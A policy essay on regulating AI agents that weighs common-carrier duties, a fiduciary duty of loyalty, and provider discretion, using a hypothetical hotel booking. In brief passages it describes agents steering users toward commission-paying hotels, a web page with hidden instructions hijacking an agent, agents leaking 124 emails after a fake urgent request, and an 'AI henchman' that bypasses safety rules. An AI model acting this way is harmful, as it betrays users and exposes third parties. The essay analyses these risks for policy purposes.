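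### Why competition may not be enough

Opponents can reply that Ruth has several agents to choose from. ChatGPT lost about a third of its share of chatbot app use in one year, so people do leave. Duties designed for monopolies seem out of place in such a market.

Supporters answer that leaving an agent is harder than leaving a chatbot. After a year, Ruth's agent has a record of how she likes to travel and access to her accounts, and a new agent would start with neither. Senator Mark Warner drafted the *AI AGENT Act* (2026) partly to make it easier for users to switch between online services.

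People also tend to use whatever is already on their phone or computer. Ramzanali and Lenhart note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that people reach AI through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants, markets whose problems the US never dealt with. *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, gives two examples of AI services built into popular products by default or even exclusively: Microsoft's Copilot in its office software and Meta AI in WhatsApp. Companies that own both an agent and the tools agents rely on, such as a search engine, can also restrict other agents' access to those tools.

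The market figures fit either view. Most of the share ChatGPT lost may have gone to Google's Gemini, whose share rose by more than ten percentage points in the same year. People may have chosen the better product, or Google may have benefited from owning Android and Chrome. *Position: Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor et al., 2025) predicts that agents will deepen lock-in whether the dominant technology companies or their challengers run them. It favors promoting agents that users control, supported by open standards and market regulation.

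Lock-in is a better argument for duties toward third-party services than for duties toward users. If Ruth is locked in to her agent, the most direct remedy is to make leaving easier, for example by letting her take her agent's memory with her and choose which agent her phone opens. A hotel has no such remedy, because if Ruth uses one agent, the hotel can reach her only through that agent, however many others exist. Competition for Ruth's business would help the hotel only if she noticed that good hotels were missing from her list, which she probably wouldn't.

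### Which rules for which part of AI

Narechania and Sitaraman divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing (rented servers), models (with their data and the connections through which developers use them), and applications such as ChatGPT. They would apply different tools of utility law to different layers.

Chipmakers could be required to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud companies would face the strongest tool, structural separation, which keeps a company out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 applied it to railways by barring them from carrying most commodities from companies they partly owned, so they could not favour their own freight. A similar rule would stop cloud companies from running AI businesses that compete with their customers. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to separate AI infrastructure from AI systems in this way, and also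 wants federal charters and safety testing. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that when asked about Amazon in December, she said it would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest equal access to models at equal prices. The access rule needs the pricing rule because a company that must serve a competitor could otherwise charge it a prohibitive price. Historically, carriers filed their prices publicly so that customers could compare them. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a common technical interface, so that a developer could replace an OpenAI model with one from Google without rebuilding its product.

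Vanderbilt University's *AI Neutrality* (2026) develops the rule for models further. It would bar model makers from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar customers, and would count their own products as customers. OpenAI could not, for example, give its own agent faster responses than it sells to a startup with a competing agent. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends "Net Neutrality for AI"*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a conflict of interest because they supply models to startups that build agents and also compete with those startups.

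An agent is an application, so most of these rules would protect companies that build agents but would not help a hotel missing from Ruth's list. Supporters of carrier duties have to extend the argument to agents themselves, which is a fairly natural step. A provider that owns a hotel booking site is tempted to favor it, just as a railway that owned a coal mine was tempted to favor its own coal. An agent version of the Hepburn Act would bar providers from owning businesses that their agents choose between, and a stricter version would also ban commissions.

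Such a ban would be much easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment. An inspector would only have to check who owns what and who pays whom, instead of reviewing millions of hotel choices. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation partly because regulators enforcing equal treatment must audit particular practices or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a company they depend on. But the ban would be drastic for Google, which already owns many of the services an agent would use, and Ruth might lose some convenience if her agent could no longer work closely with her maps and mail.

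### Arcep and the open internet

European law took a different route to a similar idea. Since 2015, an EU regulation has required internet service providers to treat all traffic equally, regardless of sender or content. Arcep, which enforces the rule in France, argues that equal traffic was always a means of letting people reach and offer the content and services of their choice. Internet providers were the physical gateways. Search engines, app stores and social networks later became software gateways, and AI services are now another. Faultless delivery of every hotel's website helps a hotel little if Ruth's agent never mentions it.

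The head of Arcep, Laure de La Raudière, compares an AI agent to a newsagent who used to sell you a paper and now summarises the news, orders your train tickets and checks your social networks for you. You might be delighted with him but still want to know how he picks what to show you and whom he has contracts with. She fears that the internet will close gradually, in the name of convenience, without anyone noticing.

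Arcep makes six recommendations:

1. Governments should reaffirm the open internet as a goal for AI, keep studying how AI affects it and, in the long term, write it into European digital and AI law.
2. AI companies and online services should connect through open, shared protocols. Programs that collect web pages should identify their purpose, so that a hotel could admit Ruth's agent but turn away a program gathering training data.
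3. AI services should get content on fair terms that pay publishers without shutting out small AI developers. One possibility is a small payment each time a program collects a page.
4. Regulators should use the laws they have. They could adapt the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, so that users can replace a built-in AI service and other companies' agents can use those platforms' tools. The Data Act could make it easier to switch AI providers and keep one's data.
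5. AI services should be easier to test, with common measures of matters such as the diversity of their sources, and more access for independent researchers.
6. Users should have more control. They should learn when an advertiser or a seller's commission influences what they see, and be able to turn AI features off, pick another provider and set the kinds of sources they prefer. Personalisation should be off until they turn it on.

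These proposals are much milder than the argument before them. Arcep offers them as material for public debate, and none would require an agent to treat all hotels alike. The third includes the closest thing to a carrier duty, a suggestion to borrow from French press law. Digital newsstands in France must accept requests from publishers of political and general news on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A similar rule for agents would give newspapers a right to distribution. It would be harder to apply to hotels, because an agent's shortlist has only a few places, while a newsstand can add a title without removing another.

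Arcep (2026) repeated its warning in July and asked the EU to take account of AI services built into established products when it reviews the Digital Markets Act. Arcep says recent European Commission work is in line with several of its proposals for that review.

### Assistant neutrality

Anita Srinivasan, a law student at Berkeley, makes a narrower proposal, which she calls "assistant neutrality". She starts from the 2025 ruling on remedies in the US government's monopoly case against Google. The court restricted exclusive deals that made Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants the default, and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but it did not address how an assistant builds its answers. Srinivasan argues that Google's position now depends on which assistant answers first and on what the answer shows, and she proposes four obligations.

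No contract could tie a phone's button or wake word to a single assistant, and users could easily change which assistant it opens. Assistants would disclose their sources, with links where feasible. Competing assistants could buy access to web indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The public would regularly get figures on the share of device and browser deals that are non-exclusive, the number of assistants granted access to data, and how often answers name their sources.

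She deliberately omits rules that would dictate how an assistant ranks websites or lays out its answers, force users through a screen of choices, or make anyone give away data. She suggests section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition, as a legal basis. The commission declined to impose a neutrality duty on Google's search results in 2013, but in 2022 it issued a policy statement that took a broader view of what the section covers. A later commission can withdraw that statement, so a statute would be a firmer basis.

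The obligations Srinivasan proposes would be cheap to meet and easy to measure. They would help Ruth choose her agent and show her which sites it used, but not which hotels it ignored. A provider could name its sources in every answer and still pick the $190 hotel for the commission. Srinivasan writes about assistants that answer questions, so she doesn't cover reading mail, making payments or sending messages, where the other carrier duties matter.

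### Translating the old duties

The duty to serve would need little change to apply to agent providers. A provider would publish its prices and accept any lawful customer who pays. Most providers already take nearly anyone who signs up, so the duty would add little burden. They could still sell several plans, as telegraph companies sold day and night service, if the prices reflected real differences between the plans. Accepting every task would be harder than accepting every customer, because tasks vary enormously in cost and danger, whereas telegraphing ten words took much the same work whatever they meant. A provider could reasonably publish a list of tasks its agent does not perform, as long as it applied the list to everyone.

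The duty to treat users equally also suits agents. Two people on the same plan should get equally careful searches at the same price. If Ruth's email suggests that her employer will pay for anything under $200, the provider should not use that to show her more expensive rooms than it shows a student with the same request.

Equal treatment of hotels is much harder. New York's telegraph act could require operators to send messages in the order received, but there is no comparable order for hotels, and Ruth is using an agent so that it will prefer some to others. Supporters can answer that even section 202 of the Communications Act forbids only unjust or unreasonable discrimination. Under that standard, the agent could drop a hotel because Ruth sleeps badly near main roads, but not because the hotel pays no commission or has quarrelled with the provider. This rule is sensible for clear cases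 but less helpful when the reason lies in a model's training and is hard to identify. Providers may also argue that a recommendation is their own speech, which the US Constitution protects.

The principle of confidentiality applies to agents too, but its limits still need to be worked out. An agent has to read Ruth's mail to find her dates, much as an operator had to read a telegram to send it. Section 222, which limits the use of telephone records to what the service requires or the customer approves, is a good starting point. Under a similar rule, the provider could use the doctor's reminder to avoid a clash with Ruth's trip, but not to sell advertising. Using her mail to train future models would be harder to classify, because training could improve her service but is hardly necessary for booking a room in Lyon. Daniel raises another problem, because Ruth's approval can't easily count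 as his.

The duty to deliver messages unaltered works well when Ruth dictates the message. If she writes "I've booked the hotel, see you Monday", the agent should send those words promptly and add nothing. But if she only asks it to send Daniel the details, there is no original to compare with what the agent sends. The duty then has to be to follow her instructions and add nothing for the provider's own purposes. That would still rule out slipping in an advertisement for the hotel, but not a clumsy summary that leaves out the cancellation terms.

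The *Carterfone* rule on customers' own devices translates fairly well to agents. An agent provider could be required to let Ruth connect any calendar, wallet or password manager from another company that met a published security standard. The standard is essential because a malicious tool connected to an agent could do far more damage than a badly made telephone. Someone other than the provider would have to write it, because the provider could use it to exclude competitors.

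Carriers also had to connect with each other. Narechania and Sitaraman point to the rule that lets people keep their telephone number when they change company, and to the connections that let them call customers of other companies. The nearest equivalents would be rights for Ruth to move her agent's memory and settings to a competitor, and for her agent to deal with Daniel's agent even if another company runs it. Neither requires anyone to judge whether a choice of hotel was fair, but both need common formats.

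### Duties in exchange for protection

Telegraph companies received benefits in return for their duties, but agent providers so far have not. Some supporters of neutrality rules would offer companies relief from liability in exchange for following them. Candeub proposes this for internet platforms and broadband, and the idea could extend to agents.

Candeub's main example is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. A newspaper can be sued over a libellous letter it prints, but not over the same letter posted by a reader in its online forum. Candeub thinks Congress asked for very little in return. He would add a mild duty not to discriminate, and encourage platforms to give users tools to block what they don't want to see, so that users decide instead of the platform.

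The bargain might protect an agent provider from lawsuits over what its users send and, as with Western Union, cap what it owes for mistakes. These protections would be valuable to a company that could no longer turn away risky customers, and they might make providers less hostile to the duties.

The bargain did not always reduce liability, though. Candeub himself quotes a 1976 federal appeals court decision that described common carriers as accepting a special burden of care in exchange for the privilege of seeking the public's business.

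The stronger objection is that an agent does more than carry messages. Suppose Ruth dictates a review that accuses the hotel's manager of theft, and her agent posts it word for word. The provider is then acting much like a telegraph company, and protecting it from liability seems fair. Suppose instead that she asks for "a bad review" and the agent invents the theft. In that case the accusation comes from the provider's system, so protecting the provider would leave the manager with no one to sue except perhaps Ruth, who never made the claim.

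A cap on damages for mistakes faces the same objection as Western Union's did, because only the provider can fix most of the causes of a wrong booking. The fairest version of the exchange would therefore protect a provider when its agent did exactly what the user ordered, and leave it with ordinary liability for whatever the agent chose or wrote itself. That protection would give providers a reason to follow instructions, but it would cover only a small part of Ruth's errand, because she specified little beyond the dates and the price limit.

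## The case for a duty of loyalty to the user

Ruth left most of the decisions about her trip to her agent. Telegraph law offers little guidance on such decisions because telegraph clerks made almost none. Lawyers, estate agents and stockbrokers do make open-ended decisions for other people, and the law requires them to act in the client's interest. Supporters of a duty of loyalty think the law should require the same of agent providers.

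The argument for a duty of loyalty also doesn't require showing that agent providers resemble monopolies, which is the hardest part of the case for carrier duties. Lawyers, for example, owe their clients loyalty even when those clients have many other lawyers to choose from.

### What a representative owes

A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. When their interests conflict, the fiduciary must put that person's first, as *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018) explains.

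Agency law applies this idea to people who deal with outsiders on someone's behalf. The person who gives the job is the principal, and the person who does it is the agent. The relationship begins when both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under her control. In the US, the rules come mainly from state courts, which often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, draws the main duties from the Restatement. The table lists these duties and shows how they apply to Ruth's trip.

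| Duty | What a human agent owes | On Ruth's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the principal; take no secret profit; do not serve the other side without consent | Choose the hotel for Ruth's reasons, not for a commission |
| Care | Show the skill and diligence normal for such work | Notice the later email that moved the meeting |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority given; follow lawful instructions | Keep the room under $200 a night |
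| Disclosure | Tell the principal what she would want to know | Mention that the rate is nonrefundable |
| Confidentiality | Do not reveal or reuse her information without permission | Keep her price limit from the hotel |

An agent who breaks these duties must compensate the principal and may also have to hand over any profit. If the provider earned $19 by choosing the $190 hotel over the $170 one, Ruth could claim the extra $20 a night she paid, and a court could make the provider give up the $19. Human travel agents earn commissions too, but the rule is aimed at commissions the client doesn't know about.

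The duty of loyalty is broad because instructions are always incomplete. "Under $200" permits a room at $199, for example. An agent may not exploit such gaps for its own gain, so Ruth doesn't have to foresee and forbid every trick. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that users of AI agents need the same protection, since writing instructions for every contingency would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

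### Where a broker and a telegraph clerk would disagree

Carrier duties and a duty of loyalty both forbid an agent from choosing the $190 hotel to earn the commission. The two conflict when the provider has no stake and Ruth's interests differ from someone else's.

Suppose Ruth dictates a message to a hotel that normally charges $170 a night: "I can pay up to $200. Do you have a room?" A telegraph clerk had to send those words promptly and unchanged. A good broker would first warn her that revealing her limit could cost her an extra $30 a night.

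The hotel replies that it has only one room left, and sends three more offers that evening. A carrier would deliver all four messages. A loyal agent would check whether the hotel was really almost full, and might delete the other three messages unread if Ruth disliked sales messages. The agent might also quote one hotel's price to another to get a discount. A telegraph company would betray a confidence if it passed one customer's offer to a competitor, but a broker might do the same as part of doing the job well.

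A duty of loyalty doesn't settle who should get the last hotel room in Lyon when two users of the same provider want it. Under New York's telegraph act, whoever asked first would have been served first, while a duty of loyalty would require the provider to get the room for both. Human agents can turn away a client whose interests conflict with another's, or get everyone's consent, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users can't do either for every booking. The problem is worse if the hotel also uses the provider's software to negotiate its prices. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, point out that an estate agent cannot represent both the seller, who wants the highest price, and the buyer, who wants the lowest. A loyalty law would therefore still need a rule requiring the provider to be neutral among its own users, and some way to keep a guest's agent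 and the hotel's from sharing what they know.

### From social networks to agents

In the best-known attempt to extend fiduciary duties to technology companies, Yale Law School professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2015 that companies holding large amounts of personal data, such as social networks, should be "information fiduciaries". In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), he argues that these companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and have no choice but to trust them. He concludes that the companies should owe users care, confidentiality and loyalty, and should share data only with others who accept the same duties.

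Balkin considered treating social networks as public utilities but rejected the idea. He argued that utility law deals mainly with access and fair prices, and social networks already wanted everyone to join and charged nothing. He also argued that a rule against content discrimination would be unworkable, because nobody can run a search engine or a news feed without judging content. His point about access and prices applies only partly to agents, many of which cost money. His point about judging content applies more strongly, because Ruth wants her agent to judge content.

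His version of the duty of loyalty is much less demanding than the one lawyers owe their clients. Companies could still show targeted advertising, but they could not "act like con artists" by winning users' trust and then betraying it for profit. The duties would bind a company regardless of its privacy policy or how many competitors it had.

Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, also suggested an incentive for companies to accept the duties. Under the plan in Balkin's *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016), a company that volunteered to be an information fiduciary would follow one set of federal rules instead of many state laws. Companies that declined would be no worse off. The plan resembles the telegraph companies' exchange of duties for legal protection, though a voluntary scheme is likely to attract the companies that can most easily meet its duties.

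The most influential attack on the proposal is *Symposium: A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, by Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. They add that a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook can connect people without it and collects it in exchange for the service. In their view, the real problems are Facebook's advertising business and market power, and fiduciary duties could distract lawmakers from both.

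Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers that company law doesn't allow directors to break a legal duty to users for profit. Directors who deliberately do so can be personally liable, and financial firms with shareholders have long owed duties to their clients. Tuch has the stronger argument about company law. But companies will still be tempted to break the duty when it is profitable, and a company that earns its money from advertisers will need closer supervision than one that earns it from its users.

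An agent seems more like a doctor than Facebook is, because Ruth's agent needs her mail to find her dates and makes individual decisions for her. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), argues that the older proposal never took hold in law because social networks lacked a defined purpose and users never delegated anything to them. Companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, and invite people to rely on them. Hartzog (2023), a law professor, told the US Senate that lawmakers should demand more loyalty, care and confidentiality the more exposed people are to language models. By that measure, a provider whose agent reads Ruth's mailbox should owe her more than one whose chatbot only suggests hotels.

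Stanford University's institute for AI policy has published one of the more detailed proposals. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would give the companies that develop and operate agents four obligations:

1. Disclose commissions, ownership ties and other business relationships that could influence the agent.
2. Do not steer users toward the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
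3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless there is informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough by itself, because a user can't judge a conflict of interest without seeing the options the agent rejected. One of their examples is an agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. But their proposal might not help Ruth soon. They would begin with fields such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist, and a provider could argue that $20 a night does not "materially" undermine her interests. Even if she finds out, she is unlikely to sue over $20. A provider that did this on a million one-night bookings would collect about $20 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues recognise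 this problem and also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC.

### Agents independent of platforms

A duty of loyalty requires a company to resist its own incentives. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents run by platforms to deepen lock-in, and they would rather change who controls the agent. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They also ask whose interests an intermediary serves and how far it shapes the dealings between the two sides. A telegraph company was a go-between that shaped those dealings very little, but they argue that today's large platforms are go-betweens that shape them a great deal and take a cut for themselves.

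Their "agent advocates" would represent only the user and could run on her own computer or in encrypted private cloud storage. An agent advocate could search a travel site on Ruth's behalf without letting the site track her, and deal directly with a hotel's representative. It would still need a matchmaking service to find hotels, but it could watch that service for unfair practices and switch to another.

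This would protect confidentiality better than a legal duty could, because a provider cannot misuse mail it never receives. It would do less to prevent steering, because an agent on Ruth's laptop could still run a model whose training favoured certain booking sites, and she could not easily tell. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want the public to have access to capable models that platforms do not own, and to the computing power to run them. Somebody would have to pay for this, and an agent that earned nothing from advertisers or commissions would probably cost Ruth more.

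In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly think tank, Sally Hubbard urges lawmakers to put traditional fiduciary duties on AI agents that do the work of human agents. She also recommends audits, strong protection against surveillance, support for competition, and limits on the largest companies' use of their infrastructure to exclude rivals. She is especially worried about prices, because an agent may have better information than an airline about how much its user would pay for a ticket.

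The same institute earlier promoted Khan and Pozen's criticism of information fiduciaries. Its positions are compatible because Hubbard keeps the competition measures that Khan and Pozen thought fiduciary duties might displace.

Instead of a duty of loyalty, Hubbard proposes that people should at least know when an agent works for a company. That seems right for a shop's own assistant, such as Walmart's Sparky. Most customers understand that a shop assistant works for the shop, and a law that made Sparky recommend a cheaper supermarket would be odd. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent about 35% more than those who did not, but this doesn't show that Sparky persuaded anyone, because people planning a big shop may be more likely to use it. The duty of loyalty should apply to companies that offer to act for the user.

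### Who would owe the duty

American common law does not currently treat software as an agent. The Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so it would treat an AI agent as the user's tool. It limits this description to "at present", and legal scholars disagree about whether more independent software should be treated differently.

The question matters less than it seems for most of these proposals. Software has no money to pay damages and no licence or reputation to lose, so a useful duty must fall on a company. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that existing agency law would impose this duty on the company, since users do not directly control what it does, so they want Congress to pass a statute. Marks thinks courts can start imposing it now, based on how a company markets and designs its product and how people rely on it. Courts might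 well protect someone whose "AI financial adviser" took secret payments. For ordinary errands like Ruth's, a statute would be a firmer basis because it would not require a new argument about trust for each product.

Deciding which company owes the duty is harder. Cheong and colleagues point out that one company may train the model, another run it on its servers and a third build the agent, while outside tools supply the information, and each can influence the result. If a small travel company builds Ruth's agent on a model that favours one booking site, the travel company may be disloyal without knowing it. Ruth's agent may also read a hotel's web page that contains hidden instructions to choose that hotel. In one experiment that Cheong and colleagues describe, agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone who did not own them called the request urgent.

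These are good reasons not to rely on a simple contract between Ruth and one company, but they do not defeat the case for loyalty. The US already divides duties among investment advisers, brokers and the firms that hold investors' money. Lawmakers could make the company that offers Ruth the agent answerable to her, and let it recover its losses from a supplier at fault. They could also create a legal presumption against a company that controls the relevant records and fails to produce them. Cheong and colleagues suggest this remedy more generally for harms from AI. Owens and Law argue that companies should not release agents they do not understand well enough to make loyal.

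### Contracts, unclear wishes and harmful orders

A company can also try to escape the duty in its terms of service. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, notes that parties can modify agency duties by contract, and that providers often use their terms to cap damages, require private arbitration and prevent users from suing as a group. Western Union printed similar terms on the back of its telegraph forms. Marks would not let companies that encourage people to trust them disclaim fiduciary duties in standard terms. According to Forkast, the draft AI AGENT Act that Senator Warner released in June 2026 would make its duties impossible to waive. A loyalty law without such a rule would probably achieve little, since few people read the terms and almost nobody can negotiate them.

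Ruth's real interests may be hard to work out. She might value a quiet room more than a cheap one, or want to stay near Daniel. Human agents have this problem too, and under the Restatement they need only interpret instructions reasonably and, in some circumstances, ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often, though an agent that asked about every detail would be useless.

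Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It puts the agent's duties and the user's spending limits, preferences and approved sellers into a contract, then tests whether an agent honours the contract in 47 scenarios, 40 of them involving consumers. A test might check whether a seller's payment influenced the agent's choice. This makes loyalty easier to test, but a long contract brings back the burden that the broad duty was supposed to remove.

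A provider can be loyal without knowing which hotel is best for Ruth, as long as it tries to serve her and does not choose for reasons of its own. An honest mistake about noise would come under the duty of care, which the law is less prepared to apply to AI agents. Courts judge a careless broker against what competent brokers do, and Cheong and colleagues note that no comparable standard exists for AI agents. They also doubt that an agent can reliably explain its own decisions, since a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. That is a serious problem for Kolt's idea of presuming disloyalty until the agent justifies its actions, but much less of a problem for a rule requiring the provider to disclose commissions, because the provider knows who pays it.

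An agent that always obeys its user could be dangerous to everyone else. Cheong and colleagues call an agent that ignores its provider's safety rules to serve its user an "AI henchman." Agency law has never required that kind of loyalty. If Ruth tells her agent to invent a bedbug problem to get a refund, it has no duty to comply, just as her lawyer would have no duty to forge a receipt. The agent should tell her that it is refusing.

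Lawful but inconsiderate requests are harder. Ruth might ask for refundable bookings at three hotels so that she can cancel two the day before she leaves. A loyal agent would probably make them. One traveller who does this is a nuisance, but if millions of agents did it, hotels could no longer know how many guests to expect.

### The people on the other side

Agency law does give outsiders some protection. A human agent who commits fraud while working for a client is personally liable for it, and the client is bound by deals the agent had authority to make. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), add that outsiders need to know that an agent is acting for someone else, so they can decide whether to deal with that person. They find that computer scientists have mostly neglected this side of the relationship. These rules would help a hotel that accepted Ruth's booking but would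 not entitle any hotel to a place on her shortlist.

Carrier law was more generous to people like Daniel because the sender and the recipient of a telegram could both be customers. If Daniel answered Ruth's telegram, he paid for his reply, and the company owed him the same service and secrecy that it owed her. When he answers her agent's email, he has no relationship with the provider. The provider must keep his hospital appointment confidential only as far as its duty to Ruth requires, and Ruth could let it use her mail for other purposes. Balkin's proposal has a similar gap. His main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which about 300,000 people took a personality quiz through their Facebook accounts and exposed the data of an estimated 87 million friends. His duties would have covered those friends because they were Facebook users too, but they might not cover Daniel, who may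 never have opened an account with Ruth's provider.

Kolt would fill the gap by making agents loyal to wider social interests as well as to their users. But an agent that had to weigh Ruth's interests against those of hotels, correspondents and society would have the divided loyalty that fiduciary law tries to prevent. Separate duties to outsiders would be clearer, and Ruth could learn the limits of her agent's loyalty in advance.

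## The case for leaving providers their discretion

Carrier duties and a duty of loyalty would both give judges and regulators some say in how Ruth's agent picks a hotel. Opponents would let the provider decide how the agent chooses. They argue that agents are new, that companies compete hard to offer them, and that general law already forbids the worst abuses. Many American opponents add that the Constitution rules out some of the duties.

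### Competition among agents

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre wary of rules aimed at large technology companies, made the economic argument to the Autorité de la concurrence in early 2026. Besides ChatGPT's loss of market share, it notes that new AI companies keep raising money, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew large even though Google and Meta started with far more data about people.

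ICLE's best example is Meta, which put its assistant in WhatsApp's search bar and gave users no way to remove it. ICLE puts Meta AI's share below 1% in January 2026, though that figure seems to come from website traffic data, which would miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp. If the share is that low despite the placement in such a popular app, defaults may matter less than supporters of carrier duties fear.

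A rule against self-preferencing could also protect the market leader. Google is ChatGPT's most serious challenger, and it competes partly by building Gemini into products that people already use. A ban on that practice might have helped OpenAI most. Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the remedies in the US government's search case against Google, refused to impose one. He wrote that he would not "hobble Google's competitiveness" by forbidding what its competitors also do.

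The Autorité de la concurrence agrees that starting an agent company is fairly easy, but it found that growing one is much harder. Running an agent costs more as use rises, and a new company has to pay to reach people who already have a built-in agent. Competition restrains a large provider only if its challengers can grow. If a rival has an excellent agent but only ten thousand users, a provider with a hundred million has little reason to treat hotels better.

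### The risks of early rules

Early in 2026, ICLE's examples of agents included OpenAI's Operator, which clicked through websites. By September, OpenAI was selling dots, which people can text. Suppose a regulator had required every agent to show its user ten options before a purchase. That rule would have seemed reasonable for a program with a browser window, but it would be a nuisance for someone who texts her agent to reorder printer ink. Providers would have to follow it until somebody changed it, which could take decades, as the main provisions of the Communications Act have lasted since 1934.

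ICLE accepts that waiting has risks too, because harmful conduct can become entrenched. It thinks regulators pay too little attention to the opposite mistake.

Opponents can also point to earlier regulators that blocked or delayed new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the American airline business for four decades. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and granted none. MCI, then a small company, applied to the FCC in 1963 to offer private lines between Chicago and St. Louis, and the FCC took until 1969 to approve it over AT&T's objections.

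AT&T later used a carrier duty against MCI. To restrain monopoly power, the 1934 Act required carriers to file their prices publicly. The FCC tried to excuse AT&T's smaller competitors because public filing made it easy for companies to match each other's price cuts. AT&T objected, and in *MCI v. AT&T* (1994) the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC had no power to waive the requirement, which left AT&T's competitors with the burden of filing too.

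This history is a good reason to avoid entry licences and counts against Narechania and Sitaraman's suggestion that AI companies might file their prices as carriers did. It is a much weaker argument against a ban on secret commissions, which a new company could obey as easily as an old one. *Carterfone*, which let competitors in, was also a carrier rule.

### What existing law can do for Ruth

Ruth's complaint about the $190 hotel is mainly that the provider misled her. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used it against paid rankings. In 2020 the agency reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU sold higher rankings to lenders while telling readers that payment did not affect the rankings. An agent that promised to find Ruth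 the best room and secretly chose by commission would be doing much the same thing.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, would apply the deception rule to how companies design AI models. The FTC (2026) explains in its announcement that companies make explicit and implicit claims about what their systems are good for. So a company that distorts its system's output to pursue an undisclosed ideological objective could be deceiving its customers. The agency's earlier AI work mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what AI could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

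The FTC's proposal is about political bias and was probably not written with hotels in mind, but its reasoning extends to them. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as undisclosed objectives that differ from what users request or reasonably expect, with ideology as one example. Earning an undisclosed commission on a hotel booking is also an objective of that kind.

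Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a company can protect itself by telling users repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of their requests. This option is the main difference from a duty of loyalty. If Ruth's provider told her often enough that it favours hotels that pay it, it could keep favouring them, and she would have to decide whether to leave.

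Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, thinks that several parts of the proposal rest on settled law, because people who rely on AI for important decisions should know when it has been built to pursue other goals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) and two other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that it would breach the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. Their objection is strong for political disputes but much weaker for commissions, because the FTC can find out whether a hotel paid a commission without deciding whether the hotel is any good.

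The proposal would also weaken state law. President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs", and the FTC names Colorado's AI law as an example. In its comments to the FTC, ICLE objects that such an override fits the FTC Act poorly. If the FTC is right, a state law that told agents how to rank hotels could be challenged on the ground that federal law overrides it, as well as on free-speech grounds.

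Ruth also cannot sue under Section 5, although many state consumer laws would let her sue. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. If her agent ignores her $200 limit, she may have a contract claim against the provider, but the provider's terms may cap what she can recover.

### What existing law can do for the hotel

The cheaper hotel has a weaker claim. It could sue if the agent falsely told people that the hotel was full or dirty. But if the agent never mentions it, the hotel would have to rely on competition law, which protects competition between businesses and does not guarantee any of them a customer. American law seldom requires even a monopolist to deal with a particular company, and with three large providers in the market, a court might not find that any of them is a monopolist.

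ICLE cites an Italian competition case against Meta as evidence that existing rules can deal with AI. The Italian competition authority opened the case in July 2025 over Meta's placement of its assistant in WhatsApp. According to ICLE, the authority has to show that the assistant and the messaging service are separate products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users have no real choice to take one without the other, and that the arrangement could shut out competitors. Existing rules can deal with AI, but a hotel would struggle to prove anything similar about an agent's shortlist, because it never sees the list.

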